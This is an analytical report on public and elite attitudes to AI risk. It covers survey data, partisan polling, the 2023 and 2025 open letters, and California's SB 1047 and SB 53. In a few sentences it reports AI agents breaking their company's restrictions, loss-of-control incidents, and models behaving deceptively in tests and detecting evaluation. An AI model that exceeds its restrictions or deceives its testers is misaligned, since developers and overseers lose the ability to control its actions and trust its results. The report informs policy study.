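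Safety mattered most to people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and less to people in India. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. These were the two countries whose respondents showed no preference for international rules, and they also lead in AI, which is a problem for anyone who hopes public pressure will produce a treaty.

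The experiment also provides some evidence against solution aversion. Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to favour government rules more than people on the right, as the climate research would suggest. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and found that ideology made no difference to which proposals people chose. But they combined the data from all seven countries, which could hide a divide in the United States, and every proposal was some form of regulation, so committed opponents of regulation had no option that matched their view.

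### Perceived risk and trust

In their 2023 survey, Bullock and colleagues tried to find out who wants to slow AI down or ban it. They measured perceived risk with four statements, one about human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They also asked how much respondents trusted governments, AI companies and AI systems.

Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for restrictions. Among people with the same levels of trust and similar backgrounds, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.59 more for bans on things such as AI smarter than humans. Trust in AI systems was associated with less support for slowing AI down (coefficient −0.18) and for bans (−0.16).

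Trust in government was associated with more support for slowing down (0.16) and for bans (0.12), but only after the researchers adjusted for other factors such as trust in companies. Without that adjustment, the relationship was close to zero. Two of the three questions used to measure trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the measure also reflects belief that regulation would be effective. It is therefore a rough measure of *e*, and its adjusted relationship with support is what the rule for backing a remedy would predict.

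These results suggest that people who see more danger want stronger remedies, but people's views of the remedies could also affect how much danger they see, as in Campbell and Kay's survey of Republicans. In the climate experiments, messages that increased belief in climate change barely changed support for policy.

Support for a ban also didn't depend on thinking extinction was likely. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction (3.86 on the seven-point scale) but leaned towards banning AI smarter than humans (4.66). Some may have thought extinction was unlikely but still too probable to accept, and others may have had different harms in mind.

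National security professionals seem to reason in a similar way. In the survey that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. But 61% said the risk was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep the United States ahead in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them put the risk below 5% and still said it had reached their limit, so a campaigner would gain little by persuading them to raise their estimates.

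The institute describes a "strong consensus" among its respondents that mandatory regulation is necessary, but the figure it gives covers only its cybersecurity experts and only cyber risks from AI. Of those 42 experts, 39 (93%) favoured mandatory rules, though they didn't say which ones. The survey received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Respondents answered before the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, so their estimates of the danger may have risen since.

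### Which warnings move people

If perceived risk does increase support for restrictions, campaigners need to know which risks to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

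Messages about jobs were the most effective, and those about children were also highly effective. Messages about existential risk were the least effective overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, although they ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether even the best one would get anybody to act. People in focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, but they published a result that many campaigners on extinction risk would not welcome.

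Campaigners who warn about job losses to win support for a pause may also attract people who would be satisfied with much less. Many people would be receptive to the warning, since Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. But someone who fears unemployment may want retraining, a tax on automation or limits on the use of AI at work, none of which would stop a company from building a system it couldn't control.

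*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of people who chose to attend a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then took questions from a moderator and the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to 57%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

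The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate before the talk was already about three times the average in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The comparison also leaves out half of those who attended. Soares helped write the study, there was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The event may show how to make sympathetic people more worried, but it gives little evidence of how sceptics would react.

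The organisers asked the audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the wording of a 2023 statement that many AI researchers and executives signed. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. The organisers didn't ask about any law or treaty, and people who favour different remedies, such as Dario Amodei and Bernie Sanders, could agree with the statement. Even unanimous agreement therefore wouldn't show which remedy the audience wanted.

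### Whether Americans are dividing by party

Until recently, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to doubt the dangers of AI, unlike those of climate change. In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 survey, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans on advanced AI, and support for slowing it down did not vary with political orientation. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, based on a 2025 survey, found that the two parties were equally concerned but had different views on regulation.

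In polls from 2026, gaps between the parties range from almost nothing to 24 points. The table includes a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), a July poll by YouGov and a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
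| Prefers mandatory standards to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | AI Policy Institute, June | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Prefers a temporary ban to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC (Labow), September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
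| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to see some risk from AI, but Democrats are much more likely to call it very serious. Pollsters will therefore find more agreement between the parties if they ask only whether AI is risky than if they ask how risky it is.

The parties also agree more about mild remedies than drastic ones. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, they differed by 5 points on standards and by 17 points on the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation. With about 350 people from each party, the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point gap probably isn't. Most Republicans still preferred the ban to no regulation. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls, although its own results include the 17-point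 gap.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on speed was 12 points in July and 22 in September. Different organisations ran those polls with different wording and samples, so the increase may not be real. If it is, most of it came from Democrats, who rose from 68% to 76%, while Republicans fell from 56% to 54%. Solution aversion would predict more of the change among Republicans, because those who disliked regulation and slowdowns should have become less worried as these measures became more prominent. Democrats may have become more worried because they distrust the president who is handling the problem. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Donald Trump was dealing with AI.

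Solution aversion could still partly explain why only 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit, and his supporters may play down the danger because he rejects this remedy. They may also be following his lead or trusting him to manage the risk. Polls alone can't separate these explanations.

A wider split is possible. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 and found that individualism and egalitarianism helped explain their attitudes to AI. Dan Kahan and others had found that the same values divide Americans over climate change.

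Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports a small Democratic lead in October.

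None of these polls shows how much AI affected votes in the November 2026 midterm elections. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey in which people in the United States and four European countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A year later, 74% of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute expected AI to become a more important political issue. Many people probably haven't thought much yet about which measures they want, and could change their answers quickly once their party takes a side.

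## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The proposed remedy changes how voters answer polls about AI, and it may also change which warnings prominent people will sign. Between 2023 and 2025, campaigners published three short texts that help test this. One called for a six-month pause, one warned of extinction but proposed no remedy, and one called for a ban on superintelligence. Several researchers and company heads signed one text and refused to sign another, and some explained why.

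### The three texts

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't pause quickly. It also asked for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation.

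The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023 and is one sentence long. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it short because "people might object to small details" in a longer text, according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. He hoped the statement would prompt people to think about policies. Calling something a priority is already a policy judgement, but the statement doesn't commit its signatories to any particular measure.

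The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until most scientists agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its introduction defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

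The table shows how some prominent people responded. "Not named" means the announcement of the 2025 statement didn't list the person among its notable signatories.

| Person | Pause, March 2023 | Extinction risk, May 2023 | Prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, AI researchers | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | No | Signed | Signed |
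| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No | Signed | Not named |
| Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI | Signed | Signed | Not named |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Signed | No | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | No | Not named |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | No | No | Not named |

Signature totals don't reliably show which text people preferred. The institute's website shows 31,810 for the pause and 134,015 for the prohibition, while Goudarzi (2023) reported just over 350 for the extinction statement on the day it appeared. The institute let anyone sign, and some of its 2025 signatures came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, whereas the Center for AI Safety presented its statement as the view of experts and public figures.

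### Why people signed one text and not another

The heads of the three leading companies all signed the warning that proposed no remedy, but not the letter that asked them to pause. Altman gave his reasons at an event in April 2023. Business Insider quotes him as agreeing with "parts of the thrust" of the letter, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reports his complaint that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said there that OpenAI wasn't training a successor to GPT-4. A six-month pause might therefore have changed little for his company at that moment, but signing would have meant accepting that outsiders could tell OpenAI when to stop.

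Hassabis had practical objections to a pause. It would have to include China, and he didn't see who would monitor it. He also thought a long pause could backfire, because chips would keep improving and many more people would be able to build dangerous systems when it ended. Hinton's view was similar. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* quotes him as saying in early 2024, "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down". He thought companies had too much to gain from speed. The regulation he considered most important was a ban on releasing large models for anyone to download and modify.

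Both men resemble Ben in the earlier example, who accepted the danger and thought a slowdown would remove little of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone by default, also resembles Ben in a way. He refused to sign the March letter because it asked for too little, and wanted governments to shut down frontier development entirely. Yet he signed the same sentence as Altman in May. He told Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that it was "a tent large enough to include me" because it sounds true whether one thinks the problem is roughly under control or nearly hopeless.

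Mostaque signed both while running an AI company, Stability AI. But the company was best known for generating images and had no model to rival GPT-4, so a pause would have held back its stronger competitors. Employees didn't always agree with the head of their company. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* lists DeepMind engineers among the signatories of the March letter.

### What a signature meant

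For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the March letter, got answers from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had signed in real hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter mentioned. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

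They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, unemployment and the concentration of power. They all wanted some regulation but differed widely on how much. One didn't want OpenAI to stop its work. Another thought that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

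Signatories with reservations may have been more likely to answer such an email, so the share of doubters among all signatories could be lower. Still, many of those interviewed accepted neither the March letter's account of the risks nor its remedy as written, so it is hard to treat the signatures as a count of people who agreed with both.

### What the comparison can't show

Between March and May 2023, the stated risks changed along with the remedy, from a long list of harms to extinction alone. This may explain why Wozniak signed both texts that proposed a drastic measure but not the May statement, which proposed nothing. Dislike of remedies can't explain that pattern. He may have been unconvinced about extinction, or perhaps nobody asked him to sign. Musk didn't sign the May statement either, although he has put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%.

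Timing is another problem. Hinton left Google between the first two texts, and Meyer notes that Hinton had avoided criticising companies while he worked there. He might therefore have declined to sign any letter in March. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff consulted Bengio and Russell while writing the March letter, so neither was responding to it as an outsider.

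Reputation may also have mattered. Meyer suspects that company heads liked the May statement because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. A sincere executive who thinks a pause is useless and a cynical one who wants good publicity would both sign the May statement but not the March letter, so no one can tell from the signatures which kind Altman is. To isolate the effect of the remedy, an organiser would have to send half of the invited people the May sentence alone and the other half the same sentence with a call for a pause added.

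The March letter may have weakened the May statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it did. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he recalls that he refused to sign the letter but was glad it existed, and says he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. In his view, opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023. This is one participant's impression, but campaigners who seek agreement on the risks before proposing remedies hope to avoid this kind of damage.

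### A ban that signatories read differently

The 2025 statement attracted a much wider range of people than either earlier text. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, along with evangelical leaders, Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. Supporters had different reasons. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.

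The signatories also disagreed about what they had asked for. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the letter an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Mowshowitz, who also signed, thought it wouldn't affect ordinary AI development for now. A regulator would have to choose between these readings, and would probably lose some signatories' support by doing so.

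Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, centred his objection on this. He argued that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would require a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of stating a goal early, but it works less well for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run will produce one, whereas an inspector can recognise a child in a factory.

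Tegmark also overstated how much the public agreed with him. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported unregulated development. He concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone who didn't choose unregulated development as an opponent of the race.

Other critics accept that a worldwide ban might be desirable but think countries would never keep to it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They respond with a model in which two rival states each choose to race or pause, and racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The states race if they think the catastrophe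 would be mild compared with the benefits of winning. If they think it would be much worse than losing, both prefer to pause, though in some cases only if each trusts the other to do the same.

This matters for people like Ben, who expect developers abroad to carry on during a slowdown. In the model, if evidence of danger also persuades foreign governments, they are more likely to stop, and a pause would then remove a larger share of the risk. The model doesn't show that this will happen, and it leaves out how hard a pause would be to verify. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute.

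### Three replies to the warnings

Some critics thought company leaders were warning of extinction to shape regulation in their favour. Two weeks before the May statement, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, a rule that large companies could afford more easily than small ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a related charge by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru that talk of extinction is a diversion by people heavily invested in AI companies. These are good reasons to give Altman's signature little weight, but they don't apply to most of the professors who signed, or to the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would do better this time.

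AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination by algorithms, objected that attention to future risks would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote in response to the May statement that people should worry about the "real harms" done by companies, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. A *Nature* editorial made the same complaint. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that governments have to deal with both kinds of risk and would do better to consider them together.

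Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes and no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that the objection is wrong about the public. But the critics also worried about funding and regulators' attention, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle whether those are diverted. A government office with a fixed budget has to choose between projects even if voters care about both kinds of risk.

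*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) finds that the two sides support many of the same policies despite their quarrel, and traces much of the quarrel to different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. The audits, watermarks and liability proposed in the March letter would have addressed present harms too, and the letter's first footnote cites a paper by Bender and Gebru. Shared measures evidently weren't enough to win over people who distrusted the diagnosis and its promoters.

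LeCun rejected the danger itself. He thought engineers would find a safe way to build advanced AI and then follow it. Hassabis said he signed in May because of confident denials like this, as he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all.

### The Dial of Progress

Mowshowitz was puzzled by two other opponents of the 2023 warnings, the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, because he thought them highly intelligent but found their arguments about AI strangely bad. In June 2023 he offered an explanation that he called the Dial of Progress. He suggested that people like Cowen and Andreessen believe public debate can't handle exceptions. On this view, a single dial controls how freely people may build and invent in housing, energy and medicine as well as AI, and any warning about AI turns the whole dial down. Someone who believes this has a reason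 to attack such a warning whether or not it is true, even if they would quietly accept a narrow safeguard against extinction.

Mowshowitz thought the theory was incomplete but partly right. He compared the situation mainly to Covid, when people mostly argued for more restrictions or fewer, and only a stubborn minority made any progress on details such as the difference between meeting indoors and outdoors.

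The dial theory resembles solution aversion, since in both cases people reject a danger because of what accepting it would lead to. But solution aversion changes what someone believes, while a person acting as the dial theory describes may say one thing in public and believe another. When a warning proposes no remedy, solution aversion should be weak, because there is no solution to dislike, but the dial theory predicts that people will still object to the warning itself. Cowen's hostile response to the May statement therefore fits the dial theory better, although he could easily have guessed that demands for regulation would follow.

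The reaction of Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, to the 2025 statement fits too. He called it a "Stop AI" letter, though it would prohibit only superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz, Krishnan doesn't expect even human-level AI any time soon, so on his own forecast the ban would stop nothing for years. Ball is a worse fit. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", and that it was the condition about proving safety that worried him. A permanent ban turns the dial further down than a conditional one, so a believer in the dial should have found it worse. (Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would really have stayed silent.)

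The theory fails as a general account of how people judge arguments about AI. The AI ethics researchers attacked the extinction warnings even though they wanted more restrictions on AI companies. Altman and Hassabis signed one of those warnings while building the technology as fast as they could. Mowshowitz himself would turn the dial up almost everywhere except AI. Bristow and colleagues list many questions that divide people who work on AI, such as whether companies should release their models openly and whether AI firms hold too much power, and the answers don't fall along one scale.

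The theory may still describe an influential group of technologists and investors. Offering them a milder AI law would help less than Campbell and Kay's experiments suggest, because they would see any law as a step in the wrong direction. Mowshowitz proposed that people worried about AI loudly support faster progress in housing, energy and science, and that their opponents stop making bad arguments against AI risk in return. Kahan's geoengineering experiment offers some support for this, since people who usually doubt climate science were more open to the science after reading about a remedy that celebrated human ingenuity. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on AI.

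### What the signatories did next

No leading company announced a pause after the March letter. In July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, to compete with OpenAI. Two of xAI's other founders signed the extinction statement.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all trained much more powerful models after their heads signed the May 2023 statement. This broke no promise, because the statement only called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a priority, and a company can claim to do that by building AI more carefully than its rivals would. The statement was also compatible with opposing positions on superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, who signed it as OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is superintelligence, while Bengio, another signatory, signed the 2025 call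 to prohibit it.

Hinton moved furthest towards supporting a remedy. He had said that slowing down wasn't feasible, but less than two years later he signed the call for a prohibition. Either he had changed his mind, or he found it easier to support a ban on something nobody had built than a halt to work already under way.

The May 2023 statement made it harder to dismiss the danger as a fringe concern. Hassabis valued it because anyone who said there was nothing to discuss could now be shown a list of serious people who disagreed. But more than three years passed before Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, in September 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had broken the company's own restrictions, which probably did more to persuade them than the statement did.

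## California's two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

Supporters of a law have to agree to more than signatories of an open letter, because a law specifies who must do what and who is liable when something goes wrong. California's legislature has passed two bills meant to prevent AI catastrophes, both by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

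The bills address mostly the same risks, including AI that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a major cyberattack or commits serious crimes with little human supervision. But SB 1047 would have made companies responsible for preventing such disasters, while SB 53 mainly makes them publish what they are doing to prevent them. The comparison resembles Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, which kept the problem the same and changed the solution, except that a year of other events separates the two bills.

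### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by spending more than $10 million on further training of a covered model. In mid-2024, models this advanced were "not yet known to exist", according to a California Assembly analysis.

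Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to state when the developer would shut the model down and how it would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could have demanded the full one.

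If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it or put it to practical use. From 2026 an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

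The most disputed provisions concerned liability. A developer had to take "reasonable care" to keep its model, and many altered copies of it, from posing an unreasonable risk. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of rivals with similarly powerful models.

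### Two letters on the same day

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation", as Pillay and Booth (2024) reported. Hinton had said earlier that year that slowing down wouldn't solve the problem, so he could support the bill without supporting a pause. Elon Musk also backed it, though he said it was a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024).

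On 21 August 2024, the two leading AI companies in San Francisco sent letters about SB 1047. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", after legislators had adopted many of the company's amendments. Anthropic expected AI to become capable enough for people to seriously misuse it in perhaps one to three years. It still disliked several provisions, including the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had happened.

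OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. It supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the American lead in AI. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Congress has still not passed a frontier AI safety law. Much of the companies' stated disagreement was therefore about what Congress would do, which more evidence of danger wouldn't have settled.

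Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. The company's main objection was to states regulating frontier AI at all, so redrafting the bill could not have met it.

### Opponents who doubted the danger

The clearest denial came from Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, whose *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024) accused legislators of "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *The Terminator*.

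Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House, questioned both the risks behind the bill and its remedy. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, and that fear of liability would stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.

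In her letter, Lofgren both doubted the danger and disliked the remedy. Solution aversion would produce that combination, but so would weighing the two questions separately. She acknowledged that the risks of open models might justify such precautions, but cited a federal review that had advised against restricting those models for now. Her objection to shutdown applied less to the final bill, which required developers to be able to stop only the models and copies they controlled.

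### Opponents who accepted the danger, or seemed to

Other opponents criticized the bill but mostly did not dispute the danger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted that government should regulate AI but said the bill's requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support open AI models, objected that the bill's definitions were vague and that its computing threshold would soon be obsolete. One critic in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* described openness as "a different pathway" to safety.

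CalChamber, California's main business lobby, sent legislators the longest list of objections in its *Floor Alert* (2024). *Floor Alert* compared the bill's liability rules to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. This exaggerates, because the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. The comparison works better for open models, because a company that lets anyone download its model can't supervise what people do to their copies. A duty that extends to altered copies is therefore much harder for it to meet.

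CalChamber also objected to the bill's threshold, which was based on a model's cost and computing power. It argued that this would burden large models even if they were harmless, and would miss dangerous small ones.

Fewer opponents probably believed in the danger than these letters suggest. Lobbyists writing to a senator have reason to praise his aims, and a person who thinks a danger is imaginary can still write a letter entirely about compliance costs. CalChamber said it supported safe AI but also called the risk of AI-assisted weapons "speculative". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called protecting Californians "a laudable goal", but its co-founder Marc Andreessen had attacked the extinction warnings of 2023.

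### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also wrote that a law for California alone might be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, so he did not share OpenAI's main objection.

Newsom's central complaint was about which models the bill covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models. He wanted evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology.

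Like Ben in the earlier example, Newsom doubted the remedy rather than the danger. If his veto message gives his real reasons, further warnings about AI would not have changed his decision. But he may have had other reasons. He never mentions liability or open models in the message, though the bill's opponents had emphasized both, and Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had urged him to veto the bill.

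### The working group's report

Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to write a report on how California should govern frontier AI. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, while Bengio, who had supported it, was one of the draft's reviewers. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025.

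The report takes no position on any bill. It first sorts the evidence by strength. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and violations of privacy had already done clear harm. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was unclear but growing, and experts' estimates of when harm would occur ranged from months to decades away. Without trying to settle that disagreement, Bommasani and colleagues recommended measures that people on either side can support and that would produce more evidence, such as publication of safety practices, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

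The separation isn't complete, because the report's motto, "Trust but verify", is a judgement about how far to rely on companies, and no experiment could establish it. But the report avoided the question of whether SB 1047 had been right, which let former supporters and opponents of the bill discuss what the state needed to know.

It also recorded what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test. Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. Google thought a model that could significantly help with major cyberattacks might be only months away. Some models had behaved deceptively in tests, and models could often tell when they were being tested. Much of this information came from the companies' own publications, so the state's knowledge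 of the danger depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency often needs separate verification, and called risk assessment by independent outsiders essential. One of their historical examples was the oil industry, which had studied climate change internally while misrepresenting the risks in public. They also advised against using computing power as the only threshold, and against thresholds based on general measures of a company's size, because small firms can build influential and risky models.

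### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), each of these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new frontier model. The law has been in force since January 2026.

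| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, to meet a duty of reasonable care | The company writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
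| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 dropped most of what businesses had complained about in SB 1047: liability for what others do with a model, compulsory shutdown, identity checks on cloud customers and the new state board. Open models would be much easier to release than under SB 1047. The leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the extra cost to them was small.

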